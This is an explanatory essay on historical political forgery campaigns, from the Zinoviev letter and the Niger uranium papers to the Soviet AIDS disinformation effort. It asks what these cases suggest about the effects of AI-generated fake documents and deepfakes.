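# What historical forgery campaigns reveal about the lasting impact of AI-fabricated evidence

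## What is a forgery campaign, and which cases can be studied?

A forgery is a document, image, recording or object that someone has made or altered to pass as something it is not. Political forgery dates back at least to the Middle Ages, when forgers wrote a decree in which the emperor Constantine gave the pope authority over Rome. Modern forgers have faked letters, war plans, army manuals and minutes of meetings that never took place, and in the 2020s some began using artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate voices and faces. People have used forgeries to win elections, argue for wars and stir up hatred.

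In a small example from the 1980s, someone anonymously gave officials in a Latin American country a forged memorandum from President Reagan calling for a permanent inter-American peace force. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Forgeries from Moscow*, the forgers invented the message but used White House stationery and a copy of Reagan's signature.

Fabricated evidence, unlike a bare false statement, is forged or invented material that someone offers as proof of a factual claim. *Psywar by Forgery*, Alma Fryxell's CIA study of 32 Soviet-bloc cases from 1957 to mid-1959, describes an episode that contains both. In April 1958 a clandestine radio station in Leipzig announced that the US State Department had secretly told its envoys to work for the overthrow of the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria. In July the Cairo daily *Al Ahram* printed a facsimile of the supposed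 order, which gave readers apparent proof of what had been only an assertion. The distinction is not always this clear, because only 18 of the 32 cases surfaced as facsimiles. In the others, somebody quoted a text or just reported that an incriminating document existed.

A forgery campaign is an organised effort to place fabricated evidence before an audience for a political end. The audience can range from one person to half the world. Fryxell linked 25 of the 32 cases into nine series, some of which ran for months across several continents. The definition also covers a single letter that East Germany's foreign intelligence service sent to one senior French official in July 1957, in the name of an American diplomat in Bonn, and never publicised.

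Provenance is the record of where an item came from and who has held it. Forgers have to invent one or excuse its absence. In 1976 a photocopy of a forged US Army manual appeared on a bulletin board at the Philippine embassy in Bangkok with a note from an anonymous "concerned citizen". A 1982 research report by the US International Communication Agency, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, describes the case. An intermediary is a newspaper, official, expert, platform or AI system that passes a forgery on, knowingly or not. The US State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) describes how the Paris newsweekly *Jeune Afrique* became one in November 1982, when it printed as authentic a forged letter that seemed to offer American fighter aircraft to South Africa. Exposure means public proof, or an authoritative finding, that an item is forged. In July 1982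 the Italian news agency ANSA exposed a fake US military memo about air safety.

"Active measures" was the Soviet term for covert operations to influence opinion or policy abroad. A State Department special report in the Reagan Library lists forgeries among these operations, along with front groups, media manipulation and agents of influence. One operation spread the claim that the Pentagon had created the AIDS virus. *Pravda* ran a cartoon about the claim in October 1986, and the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) reprinted the cartoon on its cover. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to misrepresent a real person or event, such as the imitation of President Biden's voice that New Hampshire voters heard by phone in January 2024. The lasting effects of forgery include the continued influence effect, which is the tendency of false information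 to keep shaping people's reasoning after it is corrected, and the liar's dividend, which is the benefit a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence fake.

### Invented, altered and inserted items

The army manual from Bangkok, FM 30-31B, is wholly invented. The forgers made it up as a further supplement to two genuine manuals, FM 30-31 and FM 30-31A. Anyone who doubts such a document has no original to compare it with and must argue from its form, its language and its fit with known facts.

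The aircraft letter in *Jeune Afrique* was an altered genuine item. In the autumn of 1982 the manufacturer Northrop invited prospective customers to watch test flights. The forgers took that letter and put in a new addressee, the commander of the South African air force, so that a routine sales mailing looked like a breach of the arms embargo. Ladislav Bittman, deputy chief of Czechoslovakia's disinformation department until he defected in 1968, thought this method the usual one. Most forgeries, he told The Christian Science Monitor's *Tactic*, were genuine American documents into which the forgers had put three or four incriminating paragraphs. The format and the peculiar language of officials were then already right. (Bittman had been out of the trade for more than a decade when he said so, and was describing current practice at second hand.)

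Forgers can also slip a false item in among genuine ones. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) named this method. In October 2016 hackers stole the emails of David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Kremlin, and a pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut published a selection. Several documents showed no sign of tampering. But in Satter's report on an investigative project at the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty, someone had expanded a list of articles from 14 to 24 and removed most references to Radio Liberty. The changes made the broadcaster's project look like a secret scheme to pay Russian journalists and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. This differed from simply altering a genuine document because the untouched papers around the report suggested to readers that the whole set was sound. Citizen Lab could prove the tampering because Satter handed over the originals, which other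 victims of theft may be unwilling or forbidden to do.

The practice is older than hacking. The 1982 report in the Reagan Library has a category called "composites". Its example is a bundle of American war plans for Europe, part of which a US sergeant had really passed to the Soviet Union before his conviction in 1965.

AI can now produce all of these kinds of material. Language models write letters, minutes and scientific prose in an official style on request, and voice-cloning software imitates a named person's speech. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, report that recent models can generate a whole page image, or edit an existing one, with high visual realism. They tested six detectors on fakes derived from 545 photographed documents and 545 ordinary photographs, with each detector set to pass 95% of real images. The best one caught 73% of the fake photographs but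 only 59% of the fake documents. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found, however, that publicly accessible image models copied the surface look of identity documents but failed to reproduce their structural and forensic features. Those flaws matter at a border, but probably less to a newspaper that receives a leaked memo as a photocopy or a screenshot. The National's *Dubai Police says deepfakes getting harder to detect* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) cover deepfakes in general. The expert is Hany Farid, one of the best-known examiners of digital images. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026), he estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, a rough figure that covers far more than political evidence.

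### The stages of a campaign

A complete forgery campaign has six stages. Someone makes the item, gives it a false origin, and gets an intermediary to pass it on. A decision-maker then uses it. Later the forgery is exposed, but it may still influence people afterward.

According to the US State Department, a proposal for a Soviet forgery could start at KGB headquarters or at a KGB station abroad, and a sensitive one needed approval from the KGB's leadership or the Communist Party's Central Committee before specialists began work. Most major forgeries took months, though the Americans knew of one forged classified cable that took two weeks.

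To give an item a false origin, the forgers mailed it without a return address, usually with a cover letter. The letter's supposed author claimed to be outraged by the contents and to have left the letter unsigned out of fear for their life or job. The forgers also sent photocopies, which hide the join between a real letterhead and new text and keep the original paper away from examiners.

Fryxell had unusually exact information about intermediaries in Burma. KGB officers at the Rangoon embassy received a text in Russian from Moscow, translated it into English and gave it to a newspaper under their influence. The newspaper translated it into Burmese, and the officers compared the printed version with the Russian and reported any differences to Moscow. Once the story was in print, other outlets could cite it. In June 1958 a forged letter from an American admiral to an Indonesian rebel went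 from a Rangoon weekly to a Jakarta newspaper, then to the Chinese news agency and Soviet domestic radio, in about three weeks.

The decision may be a vote, a verdict, a cabinet's choice of policy or an editor's choice of headline. Some forgers skip the press and approach the decision-makers directly. In late 1978 or early 1979, selected members of the Belgian cabinet received a letter in which a US Air Force colonel seemed to confirm that America would help China send weapons to Zaire. The Belgian government was suspicious at once, made an inquiry and never released the letter. As far as anyone knows, the letter influenced none of the ministers who received it. Even when a decision does go the forger's way, it is hard to show that the forgery caused it, because voters and ministers nearly always have other reasons.

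A forgery can be exposed at any point in a campaign. In 1960 the State Department countered a forged embassy memorandum about U-2 spy planes before any Tokyo newspaper had printed it. The bundle of war plans was denounced when it first surfaced, in a Norwegian magazine in 1967, and had resurfaced more than twenty times by April 1983.

### The cases

The cases below run from 1880 to 2024. For about half of them nobody has proved who the maker was.

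| Case | Date | Supposed author | Target | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morey letter | 1880 | James Garfield, US presidential candidate | Garfield | Not established |
| Pigott letters | 1887 | Charles Stewart Parnell, Irish leader | Parnell and Irish home rule | Richard Pigott, who confessed |
| Henry forgery | 1896 | Italian military attaché in Paris | Alfred Dreyfus | Hubert-Joseph Henry, French officer, who confessed |
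| *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* | 1903 | Invented Jewish leaders | Jews | Not established; first published in Russia |
| Zinoviev letter | 1924 | Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International | Britain's Labour government | Not established |
| Tanaka Memorial | Dated 1927 | Tanaka Giichi, Japanese prime minister | Japan | Not established |
| Rockefeller letter | 1957 | Nelson Rockefeller | United States | Soviet-bloc intelligence |
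| War plans for Europe | 1967 | US military command | NATO | Soviet Union, according to the US government |
| Field manual FM 30-31B | 1975 | US Army | US forces abroad | Soviet Union, according to the US government |
| AIDS claim | 1983 | Unnamed American scientist | United States | KGB |
| Hitler Diaries | 1983 | Adolf Hitler | *Stern* magazine, which paid for them | Konrad Kujau |
| Niger uranium papers | 2002 | Officials of Niger | Iraq | Not established |
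| Killian memos | 2004 | Jerry Killian, US officer | George W. Bush | Not established |
| Satter leak | 2016 | David Satter | Russian opposition | Unproven; circumstantial evidence of Russian state sponsorship |
| Macron leaks | 2017 | Macron's campaign staff | Emmanuel Macron | Not established |
| Slovak election recording | 2023 | Michal Šimečka, party leader, and a journalist | Šimečka's party | Not established |
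| New Hampshire calls | 2024 | Joe Biden | Primary voters | Commissioned by Steve Kramer, political consultant |

### How cases come to light, and which ones do not

The evidence for these cases varies in kind and quality. Pigott and Henry confessed. A court in Bern heard evidence on the *Protocols* in 1934 and 1935, and a Foreign Office historian went through British and Russian files on the Zinoviev letter in the 1990s. Much of what is known about Soviet operations comes from a few defectors. At a House committee hearing, whose record is in the Reagan Library, a speaker noted that only two available witnesses, Bittman and the former KGB major Stanislav Levchenko, had run active measures themselves. Archives, when they open, can settle questions that defectors cannot. Vladimir Bukovsky, a former Soviet dissident, recalls in the Bukovsky Archive's *A Phoney War* that it took him over twelve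 months to obtain secret Soviet papers, and that in the early 1990s leading newspapers would not print them even for free.

All of these sources are limited to forgeries that somebody noticed. At least two were noticed by luck and might otherwise be missing from the record. Fryxell judged the 1957 letter to the French official convincing enough to do real damage, but East German intelligence had typed it on the same machine as some of its other productions. CyberBerkut also doctored papers stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grantmaker. Citizen Lab found that this became public because another website released some of the same papers without the changes.

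Forgeries that attracted little attention are the most likely to be missing from the known cases. In *Document Forgery*, Manning calls an item a "silent forgery" when its victim does not know that it is circulating. Manning considers this kind the most damaging because the victim may never get to refute it. Fryxell thought her own list was fairly complete for the international series, which by their nature attracted attention, but she assumed that she had missed individual forgeries.

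Even simple counts of forgeries are hard to interpret. The 1982 American report put detections at roughly three or four a year from 1945 to 1975. Fryxell's total averages nearly thirteen a year for her period, or about seven if only facsimiles count. The figures need not conflict, since her period was a busy one, but a rise in such counts may reflect more forgery, more searching or a looser definition. The counts also came from American officials, who had an interest in Soviet forgeries and no reason to catalogue those of their own side.

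Fame also skews the record toward successful forgeries. The State Department conceded in 1983 that many forgeries aimed at the media were never published uncritically, or appeared that way only in openly pro-communist outlets. Few people remember these failures. Suppose forgers launch 100 forgeries and 10 work. If historians later learn of 9 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, half of the 18 recorded cases are successes, when the true rate was one in ten. Successful forgeries that were never detected bias the record in the opposite direction, and nobody knows how many there were.

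A record like this can show what is possible, but it cannot yield a success rate or a detection rate. One case with a dated trail is enough to show that a forgery can get from a forger to a newspaper to a cabinet table. The record also allows comparison within a set of cases that someone collected without regard to success. Fryxell's set comes closest to this because it includes failures, such as a Hungarian news agency's report in March 1959 of a plan to kill African prisoners in poisoned wells, which as far as she knew no other outlet picked up that year. The record can also set limits on estimates. For example, the average time to exposure among forgeries that investigators have caught probably understates the average for all forgeries, because it leaves out those still circulating as genuine.

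## Did forged documents change elections and decisions for war?

Two forgeries are stronger candidates than most for having changed an election or a decision to go to war. British newspapers published the Zinoviev letter four days before the general election of October 1924, which the governing Labour Party lost. The Niger uranium papers seemed to support a charge President George W. Bush made to Congress in January 2003, seven weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Labour would very likely have lost without the letter, and Bush would probably have gone to war without the Niger papers. Both forgeries had other effects, which are easier to show than a changed outcome.

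### The letter from Riga

Ramsay MacDonald formed Britain's first Labour government in January 1924, without a majority. He recognised the Soviet Union and negotiated two treaties with it, one of which offered the prospect of a British-guaranteed loan. In August his government dropped the prosecution of a communist editor, J. R. Campbell, who had called on soldiers not to fire on workers. The Conservatives and Liberals voted together against him over the case, and on 8 October he lost a vote he had treated as a matter of confidence. A general election was set for 29 October.

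By then the letter was already on its way through official channels. It was dated 15 September and bore the name of Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International (Comintern), the Moscow body that directed communist parties abroad. The supposed Zinoviev told the Communist Party of Great Britain to have its sympathisers in the Labour Party push for ratification of the treaties while it prepared for revolt among soldiers and munitions workers. The Comintern often wrote in this way, but according to the history site Not Even Past, the part about Labour sympathisers made this letter so inflammatory. Conservatives were already calling Labour's leaders dupes of Moscow, and the letter appeared to prove them right.

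According to The Spectator's review of a book on the letter by the historian Gill Bennett, the Riga station of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) sent London an English translation on 2 October. The station had received it from an agent whom nobody has since identified. The translation reached SIS headquarters on 9 October, though an annex heading in Bennett's 1999 official report, FCDO Historians' *A most extraordinary and mysterious business*, gives the date as the 8th. SIS sent copies to the Foreign Office, Scotland Yard and the War Office with a note calling the document's authenticity "undoubted". Bennett found that nobody in the intelligence services had tried to authenticate it, as The Independent's *Official* reported when her findings came out.

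Foreign Office officials began drafting a protest to the Soviet government. MacDonald, who was both prime minister and foreign secretary, was away campaigning and wanted any protest to be well-founded, according to The Washington Times (2018). On 24 October the officials learned that a newspaper had a copy of the letter and would print it the next morning. They sent the protest to the Soviet embassy that day in MacDonald's name, without his signature, and two hours later gave both the protest and the letter to the press. They may have hoped to spare the government the charge of hiding the letter, but the protest looked like official confirmation, and readers got the impression that MacDonald had held the letter back for weeks and acted only when a newspaper forced him to.

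The *Daily Mail* ran the story on 25 October under the headline "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters". The paper sold nearly two million copies a day, and its editor had shared his copy of the letter with rival papers the day before, so the story reached readers across the country on the same morning.

Zinoviev quickly denied writing the letter. The University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter*, a guide to documents on the affair, lists a telegram from him that the Trades Union Congress received on 26 October, calling the letter a crude forgery and an election manoeuvre. The next day he issued a longer declaration listing the forger's mistakes. The heading referred to the "Third Communist International", although the organisation never officially used the word "Third" in its name. The letter also wrongly gave his title as "Chairman of the Presidium". He added that he had been on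 holiday in Kislovodsk, a spa town in the Caucasus, on 15 September and could not have signed any official letter.

Anyone with a few genuine Comintern letters could have quickly tested the first two points. But the full declaration did not appear in English until December, after MacDonald had left office, when The Communist Review (1924), the British party's monthly, published it. Few readers of the *Mail* had any reason to believe the man who made it. Bennett writes that the Soviets routinely responded to any accusation in those years by denying everything and then accusing the accuser, so a true denial sounded the same as a false one.

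### What happened to the vote

| Party | Votes 1923 | Votes 1924 | Share 1923 | Share 1924 | Seats 1923 | Seats 1924 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5.5 million | 7.9 million | 38.0% | 46.8% | 258 | 412 |
| Labour | 4.4 million | 5.5 million | 30.7% | 33.3% | 191 | 151 |
| Liberal | 4.3 million | 2.9 million | 29.7% | 17.8% | 158 | 40 |

Labour gained more than a million votes in 1924 but lost 40 seats. It gained votes partly because it ran candidates in 87 more constituencies than the year before. It lost seats because the vote against it was less divided. The Liberals were short of money and fought only 339 of the 615 seats. Suppose a constituency had voted 40% Labour, 35% Conservative and 25% Liberal in 1923. If the Liberal then withdrew, and four in five of those voters went to the Conservative and the rest to Labour, Labour would rise to 45% but lose the seat to a Conservative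 with 55%. The Conservatives took 55 seats from Labour, but they took 106 from the Liberals.

So if the letter hurt any party badly, it was probably the Liberals, because it gave their more nervous supporters one more reason to vote Conservative. Labour people at the time certainly felt its effect. One account describes frightened women, paralysed speakers and a public that had lost confidence in the party.

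Bennett nevertheless concludes, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter*, that the Conservatives "were always going to win". They had split over free trade in 1923 but had since reunited and reorganised. MacDonald was disappointed by the result but not surprised, and he did not blame the letter. The red scare was also much older than the letter. Conservative candidates had attacked Bolshevism at by-elections throughout 1924, with good results against the Liberals, and the party distributed 36 million leaflets during the general election, many of them on Russia, religion and the family.

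The size of the victory is also evidence that the letter did not give the Conservatives their majority. They won 412 seats and needed 308, so the letter would have had to win them at least 105 seats in four days. With so many Liberal seats in play, that is not strictly impossible, but nothing in the returns suggests it. It is plausible that the letter made a big majority somewhat bigger, but nobody has found a way to measure the effect.

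### The letter's longer life

Two cabinet committees looked into the letter within a month. MacDonald chaired the first, which met on 4 November, as his government was leaving office. The ministers could reach no positive conclusion, according to a National Archives transcript of their report. Neither they nor any departmental official had seen the original.

The new Conservative prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, appointed the second committee, which decided that the letter was genuine. The official record is dated 17 November. Three days earlier, Winston Churchill, the new Chancellor of the Exchequer, had written to Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary and the committee's chairman, that the government would "in all probability" soon have to declare the letter authentic. In the correspondence, published by Hillsdale College, Churchill also wrote that proof of forgery would not have changed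 the government's view of the Soviets in the slightest. He may well have meant it, and if so the letter had little influence on his own thinking.

On 21 November Baldwin's government dropped both treaties. It would almost certainly have done so without the letter, since the Conservatives had campaigned against them for months, but the affair made it harder for the government to soften its position. Lewis Chester, Stephen Fay and Hugo Young, *Sunday Times* journalists who published a book on the letter in 1967, thought Labour was bound to lose in 1924 and that the real damage was to Anglo-Soviet relations. In their account, British attitudes hardened just as Moscow was becoming easier to deal with. A trade union delegation in Moscow telegraphed home in November 1924 about the "bad impression" that the letter and the government's response had made there.

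Labour Party members used the letter to explain their defeat. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought this was its most important effect, because blaming foul play allowed the party to put off asking what was wrong with its policies. MacDonald was angry about the way his opponents had used the letter and wanted to know where it came from, but he refused to let militant colleagues turn it into a campaign against the civil service. According to Bennett, others have raised the letter in Parliament and the press in every decade since. In 1999 The Independent attributed Labour's defeat to the collapse of the Liberal vote, but some years later it reported in *The truth about Churchill's spy chief and the Zinoviev Letter* that the letter had "helped to sweep" MacDonald's government from power.

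No inquiry has established who wrote the letter. A trade union delegation investigated in Moscow and reported in May 1925 that it was a forgery, a conclusion *The Times* dismissed the next day. That same month the prime minister's office refused Labour's request for help from Foreign Office and Home Office officials. For their 1967 book the three journalists interviewed Irina Bellegarde, the widow of a Russian monarchist, who said she had watched her husband and his friends produce the letter in Berlin. The Foreign Office responded with its own study, on which Milicent Bagot of the security service MI5 spent three years. The government kept her account secret because it contained operational and personal details.

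Bennett had the best chance of anyone to trace the origin of the Zinoviev letter. The foreign secretary, Robin Cook, commissioned her in 1998 and gave her access to the SIS and MI5 files, and she also worked in the Moscow archives. One of her main reasons for thinking the letter was forged was that Soviet ministers seem at first not to have known what the British protest was about. Her best guess was that anti-Bolshevik Russian émigrés had commissioned it from forgers in Berlin or the Baltic states, most likely in Riga.

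She could not go further with the evidence available. Nobody has produced an original, so there is no paper, ink or signature to examine. SIS received its Russian text only on 12 December 1924, two months after the English one. The contents do not help either, because they are so close to genuine material. FCDO Historians describe an apparently authentic meeting in March 1924 at which Zinoviev scolded the British communists for lack of energy and proposed a programme of agitation for them. Other researchers cannot recheck the most sensitive files. Cook told the Commons that SIS keeps its records closed because it has promised the people who help it that it will never reveal their identities (Hansard, 1998).

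It is also unclear who gave the *Mail* its copy. Many people could have done so, because by late October copies had circulated around Whitehall and the senior ranks of the armed forces. One suspect is J. D. Gregory, a Foreign Office official with debts from currency speculation. Bennett's 1999 report describes him as rash and misguided but finds more political motive in two intelligence officers with Conservative ties, Desmond Morton of SIS and Joseph Ball of MI5. She found no evidence of a conspiracy by either service as an institution. According to The Independent, a 2006 official history points to an SIS dirty-tricks operation under Morton, a much stronger claim than Bennett's. Writing for the centenary, Bennett repeated that nobody had found conclusive evidence.

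### Two election forgeries that misfired

The Morey letter of 1880 had more time to influence voters. On 20 October, thirteen days before the American presidential election, the New York newspaper *Truth* printed a letter supposedly from the Republican candidate, James Garfield, to H. L. Morey, an employer in Lynn, Massachusetts. In it, Garfield appeared to reassure Morey that employers had a right to buy labour where it was cheapest, and that he was in no hurry to stop Chinese immigration. Both parties had promised to restrict it, and feelings about it were strongest in the West.

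Garfield knew of no such letter, but he did not deny it publicly until he could see the handwriting and rule out a secretary's mistake. The story went unanswered for several days, which Democrats used to distribute copies. Reporters who went looking for Morey could not find him. Prosecutors charged Kenward Philp, a journalist at *Truth*, but never convicted him, and the letter's author remains unknown.

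Garfield won the presidency, so the forgery failed in its main purpose. But he lost California by fewer than 200 votes out of more than 160,000. The letter may have caused that loss, though with a margin so small, bad weather in one county or a popular local candidate could also have decided the state. Anti-Chinese agitation had been going on in Denver for weeks before a mob attacked the Chinese quarter on 31 October and killed a man, so no one can say how far the letter contributed to that riot.

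In Australia, a forgery hurt the party that released it. In the last week before the federal election of 2 March 1996, Ralph Willis, the Treasurer in Paul Keating's Labor government, published two letters. They appeared to be secret correspondence between the opposition leader, John Howard, and the premier of Victoria, Jeff Kennett, both Liberals, and suggested that Howard would cut grants to the states. Howard immediately called them forgeries, and journalists quickly showed that he was right. Keating struggled to get attention for his own message for the rest of the campaign because the news was about Labor trickery.

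Labor fell from 80 seats to 49. At least one writer sympathetic to the party blamed the letters for the defeat, but Labor had been in office for thirteen years and was already trailing in the polls when Willis released them. The argument is the same as the one over the Zinoviev letter, except that Labor released this forgery itself.

Labor suspected Liberal students at Melbourne University of planting the letters on Willis. A member of Young Labor later accused a Liberal staffer of forging them just well enough to pass a first look and then discredit whoever used them. The staffer denied it, and nobody has proved who was responsible. If the accusation is true, the forgers intended the quick debunking that protected Howard.

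### The Niger uranium papers

The Niger papers were a small bundle of letters and agreements, mostly in French, in which officials of Niger seemed to arrange to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium a year. Their contents reached Washington long before the papers did. The main sources for the American side are the Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report on prewar intelligence and the March 2005 report of a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman.

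| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2001 | US agencies first receive a foreign intelligence service's report of a uranium deal |
| 5 February 2002 | A second report supplies what it calls the text of the agreement |
| 24 September 2002 | The British government publishes a dossier with the claim that Iraq has sought uranium in Africa |
| 1 October 2002 | A US National Intelligence Estimate mentions the reports |
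| 9 October 2002 | An Italian journalist gives copies of the papers to the US embassy in Rome |
| 10–11 October 2002 | Congress authorises the use of force against Iraq |
| 15 October 2002 | The embassy's copies reach the State Department |
| 28 January 2003 | Bush makes the uranium claim in the State of the Union address |
| 4 February 2003 | The United States gives copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
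| 7 March 2003 | The IAEA tells the UN Security Council that the papers are not authentic |
| 19–20 March 2003 | The invasion begins |

The journalist, who worked for the magazine *Panorama*, had received the papers from a man who wanted money for them. She took them to the embassy to find out whether they were genuine. Within days a nuclear analyst at the State Department had doubts. He told colleagues in other agencies that one paper bore a "funky" stamp of the Niger embassy. The same stamp appeared on another paper in the bundle, an outlandish plan for a military alliance involving Iraq and Iran. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made no effort to examine the papers that autumn. The Senate committee found that CIA analysts did not obtain a usable set until mid-January.

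Meanwhile, in early October, the CIA persuaded the White House to take the claim out of a speech that Bush was to give in Cincinnati, partly because it thought the evidence weak. Nobody at the CIA stopped the claim in January, when Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy significant quantities of uranium in Africa. A week later the secretary of state, Colin Powell, left it out of his presentation to the Security Council.

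The IAEA took about a month to establish that the papers were forged. Its inspectors obtained genuine correspondence from several bodies of the Niger government and compared the papers with it in form, format, contents and signatures. They found gross mistakes, including a letter dated October 2000 that carried the name of a foreign minister who had left that office in 1989. On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic" and the specific allegations unfounded. The CIA did not dispute this. The Robb-Silberman commission later called the forgeries transparent and criticised the intelligence agencies for not checking the papers' authenticity sooner.

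The case for war rested rather little on the papers themselves. Congress had voted before the State Department received its copies. The October estimate mentioned the uranium reports, but not among its key judgements, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from them in the same document. The commission traced the agencies' mistaken view of Iraq's nuclear programme chiefly to a shipment of aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies took for centrifuge parts. Much of the rest of the case consisted of allegations about chemical and biological weapons, which had nothing to do with Niger, and Iraq's record of defying the United Nations.

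The forged papers influenced American intelligence before anyone in Washington saw them. The CIA eventually concluded that the earlier foreign reports were based on the papers, so members of Congress who read the estimate in October were reading the forgers' material at second hand. In 2004, however, a committee under Lord Butler that reviewed British intelligence judged that the British claim Bush cited was well-founded, because London had other sources and had not seen the forgeries when it made its assessment. American investigators who searched Iraq after the war found no evidence that it had sought uranium abroad since 1991. Exposing the papers therefore discredited one body of evidence without settling the wider allegation.

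Forgeries are rarely exposed before the decisions they support take effect, but ElBaradei publicly rejected these papers almost two weeks before the invasion. In the same statement, he said that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq meant the tubes for centrifuges. The war went ahead anyway, so by March the decision did not depend on the papers. This is weaker evidence about the previous autumn, when the charge of a revived nuclear programme was helping to win votes in Congress. A public finding of forgery then would have met a government with fewer troops in the Gulf and more room to change its mind.

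### Why the effect is so hard to prove

Late release helps a forger only if exposure takes longer than the time left before the vote or decision. In 1924 the forgery was published four days before the vote, and the full rebuttal appeared only afterward, in a small communist monthly. The 1996 forgery came almost as late but was exposed almost immediately, because its supposed authors were well-known Australians who could deny it within the hour and whom reporters had no particular reason to disbelieve. There was no such deadline for the Niger papers. American officials held them for nearly four months before the president spoke and could have exposed them with little more than a list of Niger's foreign ministers.

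Officials' handling of the papers caused the delay in that case, and it made the difference in London too. For an ordinary reader in October 1924, the best reason to believe the letter was that the Foreign Office had protested about it. The Foreign Office had relied on SIS, which had vouched for a translation from Riga without checking it. Both offices made the letter seem more credible than their evidence justified. Willis did the same for the Howard letters for a few hours, and suffered for it.

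Existing suspicion is harder to treat as a reason that forgeries changed outcomes. The Zinoviev letter confirmed what Conservatives were already saying about Labour, the Morey letter confirmed what western workers feared from eastern employers, and the Niger papers confirmed what American officials believed about Saddam Hussein. People readily accept a document that fits their beliefs, but those beliefs would have led many of them to vote or decide the same way without it, especially when the fit was close.

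Measuring a forgery's effect on a vote requires knowing how people would have voted without it. Researchers usually estimate this by comparing polls taken before and after the news, or by comparing places that got the news with places that did not. Britain had no opinion polls in 1924, and because the *Mail*'s editor had given the letter to his competitors, voters in every district had heard of it.

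The letter could easily have changed votes without a visible effect on the totals. If it moved one in twenty of the 1923 Liberal voters to the Conservatives, that would be about 215,000 votes, or some 350 in an average constituency, which is enough to decide a close seat. Yet it would account for less than a tenth of the rise in the Conservative vote since 1923, and the returns would look much the same if the true figure were zero or twice as large. Bennett makes the general point that detecting foreign interference is easier than proving it affected the result.

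The Iraq war offers no election returns to analyse, because a few people made the decision. They had several reasons for it and later had strong motives to describe those reasons in a particular way. Historians can establish which documents the officials had and when, and whether the policy changed after a document was discredited. It did not change when this happened in March 2003.

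## Why did some forgery campaigns spread while others failed?

Historians can trace how far a story spread more easily than they can establish whether it changed a vote or started a war, because each retelling leaves a dated copy. The Soviet campaign that blamed AIDS on an American laboratory allows a comparison between two attempts, since much the same story got almost no attention in 1983 but spread worldwide in 1986.

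### A letter in New Delhi

In July 1983, two months after researchers first securely linked AIDS to a virus, the pro-Soviet New Delhi daily *Patriot* printed an anonymous letter under the headline "AIDS may invade India". The writer claimed to be a well-known American scientist and anthropologist. The writer said that American government scientists had collected unfamiliar viruses in Zaire, Nigeria and Latin America, and that experts at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, had used the results to develop AIDS as a weapon. The writer also claimed that the Americans had chosen Pakistan for their next experiments and that the disease would spread from there to India.

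*Disinformation squared*, Geissler and Sprinkle's 2013 history of the affair, describes how little trace the letter left. When the story became news in late 1986, a *Times of India* reporter asked *Patriot*'s editor for a copy and never got one. London's *Sunday Telegraph* concluded that *Patriot* had never published it. The copy that historians now use came from the US embassy in New Delhi, and its date is handwritten. The State Department's later list of false AIDS stories has one entry for 1983, and the next ones date from 1985.

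The KGB probably wrote the letter. It had reputedly set up *Patriot* in 1962 as an outlet for such material, and Soviet advertising supported the paper. But no internal document about the letter has surfaced, and the KGB's foreign intelligence archive has never been open to researchers.

### The second attempt

The first firm evidence of a campaign is a telegram the KGB sent to Bulgarian state security on 7 September 1985. The historian Christopher Nehring found it in Sofia, and he and Douglas Selvage published it through the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. The KGB wrote that it wanted people abroad to believe that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments that had "spun out of control", and asked the Bulgarians to help. As evidence, it pointed to claims already published in developing countries, particularly India. If the KGB did write the *Patriot* letter, it was using its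 own claims as evidence.

On 30 October the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* cited *Patriot* as well. In December Moscow Radio's English service cited John Seale, a London specialist in venereal disease who suspected that the virus was man-made. But the following summer Seale wrote that a Soviet laboratory might equally well have produced it.

Jakob Segal was much more useful. He was a retired biology professor in East Berlin and a Soviet citizen. His wife and co-author Lilli had survived Auschwitz and was studying the crimes of Nazi doctors, so neither needed convincing that scientists could do terrible things for a government. *AIDS – its nature and origin* claims that HIV was made by splicing together two known viruses, one from sheep and one that causes a rare human cancer, in a high-security laboratory that opened at Fort Detrick in 1977. It also claims that prisoners volunteered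 for tests in return for their freedom, showed no early symptoms and carried the infection to New York. One English version is 52 pages long and has 77 references.

Specialists who saw Segal's argument rejected it. Benno Müller-Hill, a molecular biologist in Cologne, told him in the winter of 1985–86 that the evidence did not support it and that publishing such an accusation would be irresponsible. Segal's central claim was that two viruses could not combine in nature, but biologists had known since the 1940s that viruses combine inside infected cells. Researchers had also found signs of HIV in blood stored before anyone could splice genes. A reader without training in virology could not easily see these problems. Volkmar Sigusch, a professor of sexual science in Frankfurt who was editing a book on AIDS, agreed in April 1986 to include the Segals' chapter and only later changed his mind.

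The Non-Aligned Movement, an association mainly of developing countries outside the two Cold War blocs, held its summit in Harare, Zimbabwe, from 26 August to 6 September 1986. The Segals' study circulated there as a brochure titled *AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA*. Segal said that African journalists had produced it from his text. A Zimbabwean magazine reviewed it warmly, and a Ugandan weekly reprinted the review. Newspapers in Ghana and Tanzania ran the claims repeatedly, with help, according to the State Department, from Soviet news-agency staff. Media in more than a dozen other African countries carried them at least once.

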